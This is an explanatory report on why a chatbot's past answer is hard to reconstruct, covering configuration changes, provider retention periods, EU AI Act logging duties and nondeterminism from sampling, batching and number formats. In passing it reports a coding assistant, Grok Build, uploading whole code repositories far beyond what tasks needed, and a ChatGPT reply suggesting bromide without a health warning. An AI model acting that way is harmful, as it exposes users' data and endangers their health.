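# Reconstructing what an AI model told a user after the model has changed

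## What produces a chatbot's answer, and what it means to reconstruct one

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude composes a new answer each time a user asks a question. It uses a large language model, which is a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue text, and a good deal of ordinary software around that model. Companies often change both. Reconstructing an answer means working out from the remaining evidence what the chatbot displayed to a particular person at a particular time. Doctors, courts, regulators and the companies themselves all have reasons to attempt this, because people act on what they read and a dispute about it may begin months later.

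Suppose a user says that on 3 March 2026 a chatbot told her that two medicines were safe to take together, but she kept no copy. In June an investigator asks the same chatbot the same question, as closely as the user can remember it. The new answer comes from a later system, a different account and a new random draw, and how much it reveals about the March answer depends on all three.

### From the typed question to the displayed answer

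The user's words were probably a small part of the text that reached the model. The operator's software puts a system prompt before them, which contains standing instructions that users usually never see. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that a developer's own app includes a system prompt by default, while access through the programming interface (API) may come with none. An investigator who uses the API may therefore be testing a different setup from the one the user had. The company can also change the system prompt without changing the model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record such a change on 22 January 2026, which made GPT‑5.2 Instant more conversational.

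The software may also add memory, meaning saved facts about the user and passages from her past chats. If she had mentioned a kidney condition in January, it could have been included in the March request without her typing it again, and it would be missing from the investigator's account. ChatGPT now displays some of the memories behind an answer, though OpenAI cautions in *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) that the display may omit some of what shaped the reply. If the chatbot searches the web, the pages it retrieves also become part of the input. By June, a drug-information page may have changed, or the chatbot may search the web for a question it answered without searching in March.

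Routing then determines which model and which servers handle the request. For instance, ChatGPT moves paying users of GPT‑5.4 Thinking to a smaller model, GPT‑5.4 mini, once they reach a usage limit. A model consists of weights, the numbers set by training. A snapshot is a fixed, dated release of those weights.

From the assembled input the weights yield a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Software draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This is sampling, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities along the way:

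P(answer | input) = p(token 1 | input) × p(token 2 | input, token 1) × …

Suppose that after the words "Taking these together is" the token "generally" has probability 0.8 and the token "not" has 0.2. One request in five then turns towards a warning, and the tokens that follow build on whichever token was chosen. The set of answers that can arise from an input, each with its probability, is the output distribution. The user saw one draw from it. The distribution changes with settings such as temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more or less likely, and with the amount of reasoning the model may do before it answers. In January 2026 OpenAI mistakenly lowered that amount for one setting of GPT‑5.2 Thinking, then restored it on 4 February, without changing the model's name.

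The last step is filtering the model's answer, and some systems also filter the user's question before the model receives it. Filters are often smaller models that classify text, and they can block a question or replace an answer. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filtering by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so the same model can give different results through the two. Because of filters, the text a model generated may differ from the user's exposure, meaning what appeared on her screen.

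A configuration is all these parts at one moment, together with the hardware and serving software they run on. The chatbot's name is not enough to recover the March configuration. If it were, reconstructing the March answer would be fairly simple.

### Why a model name does not identify a configuration

Suppose the chatbot was ChatGPT on its default setting. OpenAI's announcements for the period give this sequence:

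| Date in 2026 | Change | New model name? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | OpenAI releases GPT‑5.3 Instant | yes |
| 16 March | OpenAI revises its follow-up tone and removes teaser phrasing | no |
| 5 May | GPT‑5.5 Instant begins to replace it as the default | yes |
| 28 May | OpenAI revises the style and quality of GPT‑5.5 Instant | no |
| 9 June | Improved personalization begins to reach free accounts | no |

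The user asked her question on a release day. The notes give no hour, so she may have reached either GPT‑5.3 Instant or its predecessor. In June, the investigator could have selected GPT‑5.3 Instant in the settings of a paid account, because OpenAI kept it available there for three months after 5 May. But this would presumably have been the version revised on 16 March. OpenAI may also have made changes that it did not announce.

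One model name can also refer to two versions at the same time. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that in August 2026 the company changed GPT‑5.6 Sol for ordinary chats but not for its Work and Codex products. More specific names would help, but of the seven providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample that ran both a chatbot and an API, none disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using.

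Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, supply exact terms for the problem. They start from a resolution, a mapping *r* from identifiers (such as model names) to configurations. An identifier *i* is a stable reference over a context *C* if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same configuration for every observation *c* in *C*. The context may be a stretch of time, a region, a group of users or a combination of these. Stability therefore always depends on how widely someone wants to use the name. With the dates above:

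*r*("GPT‑5.3 Instant"; 10 March) = *s*₁

*r*("GPT‑5.3 Instant"; 20 March) = *s*₂

The name is stable from 4 to 15 March if nothing else changed, but it is not stable over the whole month, because *s*₁ and *s*₂ differ.

Ristea and Mavroudis split a claim such as "GPT‑5.3 Instant describes these two medicines as safe together" into two assertions, that some configuration behaved this way and that other people who use the name reach that same configuration. The claim is bound for a given context if the name leads to one recoverable configuration throughout that context, and unbound otherwise. This claim is bound for someone who wants to check it only between 4 and 15 March, but unbound for someone checking on 20 March. If the second person got a warning about the medicines, the original report could be wrong, they could have asked differently, or the system could have changed, and the name would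 not help them tell which.

An unbound claim may still be true of *s*₁, and a bound claim may be false, since the user could misremember an answer from a system that never changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis wrote their definitions for security claims, such as a finding that a model refuses dangerous requests. If the definitions were applied strictly to a consumer chatbot, almost no reference would count as bound. Two users with different memories are already in different configurations, and the backend identifiers that OpenAI returned varied even for dated snapshots. But a reference fails only when the configurations differ materially, so much depends on which differences count as material. A revision that removes teaser phrases may or may not affect advice about medicines, and the release notes do not contain enough information to tell.

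### Records, replays and later probing

One of the three kinds of evidence that can connect a later inquiry to the earlier answer is a record, which is something stored at the time, such as a saved chat, a screenshot, or an entry in the company's logs. Records of the same event can differ, because a screenshot shows what appeared on the screen, while a log of the model's output may contain text that a filter then replaced. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters, and not just those of the model.

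A replay runs the original recorded input again through the original configuration, or the nearest one available. It therefore needs a record of the input, which nobody has yet in the medicine case. Even with that record, a replay may not reproduce the original answer. *NovaFabric* (2026), a September paper on a tool that records the work of AI agents (programs in which a model carries out tasks), defined exact replay as running the task again with the same weights, software, data and environment. It allowed that even then the result may differ from the original unless the original run was deterministic. The tool's October documentation, also titled *NovaFabric* (2026), calls running a prompt again next month on a hosted model, one that runs on the provider's servers, "a new experiment". By then the tool's "exact" mode no longer reran anything and only reported whether a record met the conditions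 for an exact replay.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes another way to handle the randomness. The method records every unpredictable input so that the ordinary software around the model can run again identically, leaves only the model call random, and reports how often the replayed model takes the same action as before. A model on a local machine replayed exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed random seed (the number that starts the random draws). Hosted models vary even at temperature 0, the setting that should remove the randomness of sampling. Abraham and Bucknall also caution that a seed or temperature setting can reduce variation within one snapshot but does not guarantee that the provider still serves that snapshot.

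Probing means asking a system questions now to learn how it behaved earlier. The investigator does this in June, and it is often all that anyone outside the company can do.

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who arrived at a hospital believing that his neighbour was poisoning him. For three months he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide, after reading in a ChatGPT answer that bromide can replace chloride. He spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning. His doctors had no log of the conversation. They inferred from the timeline that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0, and they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride. The reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but it contained no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

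This makes the patient's account more credible, because it shows that one of the two candidate versions could produce the kind of answer he described. But the report describes only one reply, which gives little idea of how often such answers came up, and no test of version 4.0. The reply also cannot show whether the patient received a warning, the most important detail for judging the chatbot's part in his illness. By his own account, the substitution was probably meant for purposes such as cleaning. The doctors wrote that they would "never be able to know with certainty" what he had read.

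### Four questions about one answer

Someone who asks "What did the chatbot tell her?" may want to know the exact words, the kind of answer she probably saw, how many people saw something similar, or what caused the answer. People in disputes tend to shift between these questions, and evidence that helps answer one may be nearly useless for the others.

Recovering a chatbot's exact words requires a record of them. In principle, a replay could regenerate the words if the system were local and deterministic and someone had saved every input, but a consumer chatbot doesn't meet those conditions. Even if the June answer matched the user's recollection word for word, it would be a new answer, not a record of the original.

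For many purposes, it is enough to know whether she read a reassurance, a warning or a refusal. The investigator then needs to estimate the output distribution of the March configuration, meaning how likely it was to give each kind of answer. This requires the wording of her question, any earlier turns of the conversation, the relevant account settings, a dated list of changes since March, and many answers sampled from the closest system available. It also matters whether those changes made the model more or less accurate. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT‑5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims (false statements given as fact) than GPT‑5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in fields such as medicine, law and finance. A correct answer in June is therefore weak evidence that the March answer was correct. An incorrect June answer would be stronger evidence that the March answer was wrong,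 since the older model erred more often on such prompts, but an average over many prompts cannot establish what she was told about these two medicines.

The number of users affected depends on how many people asked and how often the answer was wrong. If 2% of answers are wrong, about 200 people see a wrong answer when 10,000 ask, and about one does when 50 ask. Repeated testing from outside can at best estimate the percentage. The number of people who asked has to come from the company's traffic data. InfoQ (2025) reports that a routing error at Anthropic affected 16% of requests to its Claude Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour of 31 August 2025, a figure that outside tests could not have produced. Because the figure is a share of requests, even Anthropic would have needed further data to say how many people read a worse answer because of the error.

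Finding out why the system gave the answer requires the most evidence. Ezell and colleagues list logs from each component, change logs for every version, and any reasoning the model wrote out before answering, though they caution that this reasoning does not always match what produced the output. For reconstruction, they add the exact version, the seed and temperature, and access to the same model in the same environment. An investigator with all of this can change one part, hold the others fixed, and see whether the answer changes.

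Even a company that has such access may find the work slow. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes around the models: a lower default for reasoning effort, a bug that discarded earlier reasoning on every turn of some sessions, and a line in the system prompt that limited the length of answers. The changes affected different users at different times and did not affect the API. At first Anthropic could not reproduce the problem through staff use or tests, in part because unrelated internal experiments were hiding the bug. It took more than a week to find and confirm the bug's cause. Anthropic found the harmful prompt line by removing lines from the system prompt and running a broader set of tests, one of which showed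 a 3% drop in performance.

Although the June investigator cannot see the system prompt or remove a line from it, she can vary what she types, switch memory off, or mention a kidney condition and ask again. If the answer changes, she has found a factor that can change it in June, and has a reason to ask the user whether that factor was also present in March.

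## Which records of a conversation exist, and how long they last

The user who asked about two medicines on 3 March kept no copy of the answer, but someone else may have one. If she was logged in, the conversation is probably still in her account. If she reached the chatbot through a pharmacy's app, the pharmacy may have logged the conversation, and the company that runs the model probably kept its own copy for a while. Some of these copies last for years, but others disappear within a month, often before anyone thinks to dispute the answer.

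### The user's own copies

Her chat history is the first place to look. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, regular and archived chats stay in the account until the user deletes them or a workspace policy removes them, so in June she could scroll back to March. If she has deleted the chat, neither she nor OpenAI's support staff can restore it. Files follow a separate schedule. A list of prescriptions that she saved to ChatGPT's library would remain after she deleted the conversation about it. In a company workspace, some files expire after 48 hours, while the chats about them remain.

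People who use a chatbot without logging in have no history to search. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, does not keep these conversations for the user after the session (xAI, 2025). It may keep the text anonymously, but then nobody could find it by the user's name.

An export is a file of the account's conversations that the user downloads. It usually covers whole conversations, which makes it harder to mislead with than a single image, but anyone can edit the file before passing it on. An investigator can watch the user open the chat in her live account, or request a new export, so that the text comes straight from the company's servers. However, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists imported chats among the activity in a Gemini account, so finding a conversation there does not prove that Gemini wrote it.

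Screenshots are good evidence of what a user saw, because they capture the text after any filtering. They are also the easiest copies to forge, because ordinary browser tools let a person change the words on a web page before capturing it, without an image editor. A genuine screenshot can also mislead if the user told the chatbot to repeat a particular sentence and cropped out that instruction. If the screenshot matches the full conversation in the live account, that largely rules out both problems.

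A shared link opens a copy of the conversation on the company's website, where the user cannot edit it. Anyone with the link can read it. Grok users can withdraw their links at any time, but other copies sometimes survive. Fortune (2025) read Grok conversations through Google Search because xAI had published the share links on Grok's website and left them open to search engines, apparently without the users' knowledge. This was a serious privacy lapse, and it also gave investigators copies that neither the users nor xAI fully controlled.

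### Logs kept by a business that built on the model

Suppose the pharmacy's app sent her question to a model through the API. The pharmacy's software would have built the input from its system prompt, any drug information it retrieved, and her words. A good log would contain all of this, the model name and settings the software requested, and the reply it received, so it could be much more complete than her chat history.

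She has no control over whether such a log exists. The IARDC, which regulates lawyers in Illinois, points out that when a product uses a model through an API, the product's provider controls the retention setting, not the user. She would have to ask the pharmacy for a copy. In the European Union, she could base that request on her right of access to personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

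The pharmacy may have few records to give her. *Security*, a page in xAI's developer documentation (which now uses the name SpaceXSI), describes an optional setting that records the full request and response for each API key. A business that never switched it on has only what its own software saved. According to Google's *Data logging and sharing*, a developer's Gemini API logs expire after 55 days by default. The developer can shorten this to as little as 7 days, or copy selected logs into a dataset that has no set expiry. OpenAI keeps compliance logs for business workspaces for 30 days, and customers who want a longer record must keep downloading them.

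A business can usually edit its database, and it may have a reason to do so in a dispute about its product. The model provider's log would be a useful check on the database, but by June it has probably been deleted.

### How long the providers keep their copies

A retention period is how long a company keeps a conversation before deleting it. These are the ordinary periods, before exceptions:

| Type of conversation | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | xAI |
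|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved consumer chat | until the user deletes it | until the user deletes it | 18 months by default | until the user deletes it |
| Deleted consumer chat | up to 30 days | up to 30 days | up to 3 years if a person reviewed it; otherwise Google's general deletion rules | up to 30 days |
| Temporary chat | up to 30 days | up to 30 days (business accounts) | 72 hours | up to 30 days |
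| Developer traffic | up to 30 days, longer for some features | up to 30 days | 55 days by default for the developer's own logs | 30 days |
| Zero-retention contract | no prompts or answers after processing | no prompts or answers, but 30 days for the most capable models | offered on Google Cloud | nothing written to disk |
| Date of policy | consumer page undated; developer page later than 24 September 2026 | undated; 30-day rule for the most capable models from 9 June 2026 | consumer 5 May 2026; developer page undated | consumer 12 May 2025; developer 10 October 2026 |

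Anthropic's retention periods come from its *How long do you store my data?* for consumers and *How long do you store my organization's data?* for businesses. xAI's consumer page is old, but ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, quotes the same 30-day limit from xAI's 2026 terms.

A temporary Gemini chat about the medicine on 3 March would have expired on 6 March. OpenAI's copy of a temporary ChatGPT conversation from the same day would have expired by about 2 April. An ordinary Gemini chat would last until September 2027 unless she had changed the retention period to 3 months, 36 months or no limit.

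Several exceptions lengthen these periods. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as violating the usage policy, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. For as long as five years, it could therefore have a score showing that something in the chat had looked wrong, but no text to check the score against. Anthropic also keeps data associated with feedback for five years, so the user might have preserved the answer by accident if she had pressed the thumbs-down button in March.

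Chats that are kept longer can't always be traced to the user. If the user allows training, Anthropic may keep chats in its training systems for up to five years, but without the details that link them to the user. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, and the reviewed copies remain even if the user deletes the activity.

The retention policy in force when a conversation took place matters more than the company's current one. For example, the five-year retention period Anthropic introduced in 2025 applied only to new or resumed chats. Courts can also order a company to keep records it would normally delete, as one did in The New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI.

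A company can also erase records earlier than its policy suggests. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that a researcher found xAI's coding assistant, Grok Build, uploading entire code repositories. In one test it sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. Elon Musk, the chief executive, responded by promising to delete all user data uploaded before then. Deleting the data protects customers from further leaks but may also destroy the evidence of what the tool did for them. Axios noted that it was unclear how customers could verify the deletion.

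### Zero-retention contracts

Some business customers arrange for the provider to keep no prompts or answers. OpenAI and Anthropic approve these arrangements individually, while xAI lets many customers turn the setting on themselves. SpaceXSI warns that it can never recover or produce content deleted under this setting, and advises most customers against using it. A header in each API response shows the developer whether the setting is active, but the pharmacy's customer would not normally see it.

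Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and OpenAI still keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. These records would not help anyone recover an answer about medicines.

In June 2026 Anthropic narrowed its zero-retention promise for its most capable models. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it keeps prompts and outputs from Mythos-class models, including Claude Fable 5, for 30 days even when a customer has a zero-retention contract, though it has exempted some organisations. Anthropic says it does this because some attacks become visible only across many requests. By default no employee can read the retained text, and a log that reviewers cannot alter records every access by an approved reviewer. Anthropic expected the change to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews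 zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

OpenAI chose a different approach in August. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks on content that stays on the customer's infrastructure, or that OpenAI stores under encryption keys the customer controls. OpenAI receives only an alert identifying the kind of activity. In a later dispute, the customer would have the only readable copy, and the end user would depend on the customer being willing to produce it.

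### What a complete record would need

Even an authentic copy of the conversation leaves out most of the configuration. This is roughly what an investigator would want, and what an ordinary export or transcript provides:

| Part of the record | In an ordinary export or transcript | Where else it may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Input as sent to the model, with memory and earlier turns | the typed words, but not everything added to them | business's log, provider's log |
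| Snapshot | at most a model name | provider's deployment history |
| System prompt | usually absent | business's log, provider's version history |
| Retrieved text | at most links or short quotations | business's log, web archives |
| Sampling settings and reasoning effort | usually absent | business's request log |
| Filter decisions | at most a visible refusal | provider's classifier results |
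| Displayed output | the saved answer, which may differ from the screen | screenshot, app's display log |

Links are a poor substitute for retrieved text because the publisher may have corrected the page since March. The investigator could then blame the model for an error that was in the earlier version of the page.

Records also often omit filter decisions. OpenAI's logs for detecting abuse may contain classifier outputs as well as prompts and responses, but a classifier's output does not show whether the app then changed the answer. Only a record of the displayed output would show that.

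Most of the missing parts contain little or no information about the user. A provider could store each version of its system prompt once and attach a short version number to every conversation, and could do the same for model snapshots, filters and default settings. Some companies already publish system prompts. A dated history of these versions would remain useful for years after the conversations were gone, because an investigator could still learn which configuration was in use on a given date. Memory and retrieved documents are harder to store this way because they can be as private as the user's question.

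### The logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use.

Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* notes that Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the period. The Act's ten-year rule, in Article 18, covers technical documentation, although Bernstein's *EU AI Act Article 12 evidence pack*, a guide from a software project, gives ten years for some logs.

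None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. It is not obvious whether a routine model update would count as a significant change.

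A general chatbot is probably outside the duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of the Annex III fields. Whether the duties apply depends on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines by the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A chatbot offered for general use does not become a hiring system because one employer pastes a CV into it. Google also tells users not to rely on Gemini for diagnosis or treatment, which makes a medical purpose harder to establish. The duties could apply to a company that built a product on the same model and sold it to rank job applicants or as a medical device.

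Even a covered system might not keep the words of an answer. Article 12 refers to relevant events and does not expressly mention prompts or outputs. It sets minimum contents for logs only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd: the time of each use, the database checked, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. A hiring tool would be hard to trace without its outputs, so a careful provider would presumably log them, but it is arguable whether Article 12 requires this.

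Under the 2026 amendment, the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, can order an operator it supervises to keep all data needed to check compliance with the Act. This power may come closer to covering ordinary chatbots. Article 75(1) of the Act as first adopted put a system under the Office's supervision when the same company had developed both the system and its general-purpose model, as with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Such an order might preserve relevant conversations, but it would serve the regulator's inquiry and would not recover anything the company had already deleted.

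### The case for deletion, and some alternatives

Companies have good reasons not to keep everything. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and other people's secrets. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* examined six developers' privacy policies and found that all six appeared to use chats for training by default, and that some kept the data indefinitely. It identified security risks in indefinite storage, among other problems. The Grok Build uploads could have included passwords and access keys, which customers might have to replace even after the uploads are deleted.

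The EU's GDPR bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than necessary (Article 5(1)(e)), and ConductAtlas treats OpenAI's default 30-day retention period for API data as relevant to meeting that requirement. A possible future dispute can justify keeping some records, but it is a weak reason to keep everyone's conversations for years. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but these were still under negotiation when the AI Act amendment took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

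One way to reduce the conflict is to give the user the evidence. When the chatbot answers, the provider could put the question, answer, time and configuration identifiers into a record *m*, and compute a hash *h* = *H*(*m*). A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the record. The provider then signs it with a secret key *k*:

*s* = Sign(*k*, *h*)

The user's app stores the message *m* and its signature *s*, so the provider can delete its own copies. In June, anyone with the provider's public key can check the signature against the stored message. If the user had changed "generally safe" to "not safe", the check would fail.

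Such a signature would show that the company's software issued the text. The company would have to sign after the last filter to show what she read, and even then she might have read only the first line. She could present one signed answer and leave out the instruction that produced it, so the signature should cover the whole conversation. She would lose the evidence if she lost her phone and had no backup.

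A hashed log has the company keep fingerprints without the conversations. It can chain the entries together:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *m*ₙ)

Each hash depends on the one before it, so altering an old entry breaks every later link. The company could still rewrite the entire chain, unless it regularly gave the latest hash to someone outside the company. Bernstein's evidence pack uses a similar chained audit log, and an auditor can verify the pack offline. If the user produced a saved copy of her conversation, the company could check it against the log without having stored its text.

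If everyone has deleted a conversation, no one can recover it from the hashes in the log. However, someone with access to the log might be able to discover what was said by hashing likely questions and answers until one matched. Adding a long random number to the conversation before hashing it would prevent this, provided only the user kept the number, though a hash tied to the user's account might still count as personal data.

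De-identified samples help with a different question, namely how many people received a wrong answer. Suppose 10,000 people ask about the two medicines, 2% get a wrong answer, and the company keeps a random 1% of the conversations with names and account details removed. The sample then has about 100 conversations, of which two would be wrong on average. The probability of catching at least one is

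1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The sample has a 1% chance of including this user's conversation, and with her details removed, probably nobody could tell which one was hers. The calculation is also valid only if the sample is random. Chats that a safety system flagged, that a user complained about, or that came only from people who allow training could have a very different error rate.

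## Why the same question gets different answers

Even if the investigator in June had access to the March configuration, with the same weights, system prompt and memory, she could still get a different answer from the one the user read. Most of this variation comes from the random draw of each token, and a smaller part from rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

### Sampling and temperature

The model gives every possible next token a score, or logit. Software then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

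*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, *T* is the temperature, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Suppose that after the words "This combination is" only three tokens have scores high enough to matter:

| Next token | Score | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 2 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| risky | 1 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
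| dangerous | 0 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

At *T* = 1 the exponentials are e² ≈ 7.39, e¹ ≈ 2.72 and e⁰ = 1. They add up to 11.11, so "safe" has probability 7.39 / 11.11, or about 67%. Halving the temperature doubles each score before the software takes the exponential, which widens the gaps. The chance that the sentence turns into a warning falls from about 33% to 13%, although the model and the question are the same.

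The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is exp((*z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ) / *T*). As *T* approaches zero, this ratio grows without limit when *z*ᵢ is the higher score, so the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1. Software treats a temperature of zero as an instruction to pick that token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

To estimate what users probably saw, an investigator should test at the temperature they had, if she can find out what it was. Temperature zero gives steadier results, but in this example she would read "safe" every time and never learn that a third of users at *T* = 1 saw a warning. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models' answers, repeats a similar caution from earlier work, where lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 shifted the expected score on one true-or-false test from 2/3 to 3/4.

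Developers often cannot set a model's temperature. OpenAI's GPT‑5 series of reasoning models does not allow it, as *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) notes. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment in which language models took a graduate economics exam, describes a less obvious problem, which is that a temperature setting can be accepted but have no effect. A request for temperature zero sent directly to OpenAI returned an error, but the intermediary service OpenRouter accepted such a request and the model used its default. DeepSeek's reasoning model also accepts the setting and ignores it. Someone could therefore report in good faith that results were produced at temperature zero when they were not.

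### How one early difference changes the rest

Each token depends on the ones before it, so an answer that starts with "safe" may go on to discuss the usual doses, while one that starts with "risky" will probably explain the danger and suggest calling a pharmacist. The two answers can have little in common even though they came from the same probabilities.

Even small chances of a difference add up over a long answer. If two answers that have matched so far have a 1% chance of diverging at each token, the chance that they still match after 300 tokens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An investigator who fails to reproduce the exact wording a user reported has therefore learned very little about whether the user remembers it correctly.

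A difference in the first reply also affects later turns. The user in March might have asked how far apart to take the pills if the first reply was reassuring, or asked for an alternative if it was a warning. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment with a health chatbot, compared models only on the first turn of each conversation, because what patients typed next depended on their reaction to the original chatbot's reply.

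If the investigator types the user's second question after a different first reply, she is testing a different conversation from the one the user had. With a transcript of the earlier turns, she could send them through the API as fixed text and generate only the disputed answer. Without a transcript, she can test only the opening question with much confidence.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

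Greedy decoding involves no random draw, so it ought to give the same text every time. In practice it often doesn't, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step. With three significant digits, the order of addition matters:

(1000 + 4) + 4 → 1000 + 4 → 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) → 1000 + 8 → 1010

Rounding removes each 4 in the first sum, while the second sum adds the 4s together before rounding can remove them. A model's scores come from a vast number of such sums, so adding in a different order changes the scores slightly. This is usually harmless, but if two tokens have nearly equal scores, the change can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer follows the new token. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, accordingly describes temperature zero as a way to reduce variation, and the remaining variation as limited to the few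 items where two options are nearly tied.

The calculations that produce a model's answer almost never depend on which core of a graphics processor (GPU) finishes its part of a sum first. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same GPU gave exactly the same result 1,000 times. It argues that the cores' unpredictable finishing order, though a common explanation, is not the main reason the order of addition changes between two identical requests.

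The main cause, according to Thinking Machines Lab, is batching. To save time, a server processes many users' requests together, and the programs that do the arithmetic (kernels) divide up the sums differently depending on how many requests there are. Ordinary kernels are not batch-invariant, which means the same request can get different results in batches of different sizes. The number of other people using the chatbot at the same moment on 3 March could therefore have affected the user's answer, although nothing they typed did. A log of her conversation would not normally record how busy the server was.

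Thinking Machines Lab tested this with Qwen3‑235B, a large model whose weights anyone can download. It sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab used batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical.

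That result suggests exact replay is achievable, but it is slower. In a speed test on a smaller model, the standard software finished in 26 seconds and the improved deterministic version in 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, another program for serving models, adopted the same approach. Batch-invariant kernels guarantee the same output only on the same hardware and software versions, and *GYROval* reports that hosted APIs offer no guarantee.

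*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that making models deterministic is a mistake, because a single fixed answer per prompt hides the range of a model's behaviour, including rare but dangerous replies. This is a good reason not to test only at temperature zero, but a weaker reason to reject repeatable arithmetic. A provider could use batch-invariant kernels, give every request a new random seed, and store it. Users would still get varied answers, and the provider could replay each one for as long as it kept the same system running.

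### Hardware and number formats

Hardware can have a large effect when a model reasons at length before answering. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) in 12 settings, all with greedy decoding. The settings combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests.

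They repeated the tests in three number formats. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, 23 of them for the digits after the leading one. FP16 and BF16 use 16 bits, with 10 and 7 for those digits, so they round more coarsely. BF16 is a common choice for running models because it saves memory and time. On 30 problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, accuracy varied across the 12 settings by these standard deviations, in percentage points:

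| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek‑R1‑Distill‑Qwen‑7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek‑R1‑Distill‑Llama‑8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5‑7B‑Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama‑3.1‑8B‑Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

With only 30 problems, one changed answer moves the accuracy by more than three points, so the figures are rough. On a larger set of 500 problems, accuracy varied less, by about one point for the first model in BF16. But the text of over 90% of that model's answers still differed somewhere between settings in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

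In one example from Yuan and colleagues, the token "know" was more probable than "have" in one setting (49.75% to 43.91%), while "have" was more probable in another (46.65% to 46.64%). FP32 nearly removes such reversals, but it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues reduced the memory use by storing weights in 16 bits and calculating in 32. They did not run large-scale tests on models above 70 billion parameters, so these effects may be larger or smaller in the biggest chatbots.

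*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, September 2026) isolated the effect of number format by switching from BF16 to FP16 while keeping the GPU, model and prompt the same. Repeated runs in the same format gave the same text, but 49–100% of answers differed between formats, depending on the model and task. A company with a repeatable system could therefore still fail to reproduce a logged answer on a backup server that used the other format.

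They also give the exact condition for a swap. Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be the scores of the leading token and the runner-up, and let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the changes in those scores from one format to the other. The runner-up overtakes the leader if

*d*₂ − *d*₁ > *z*₁ − *z*₂

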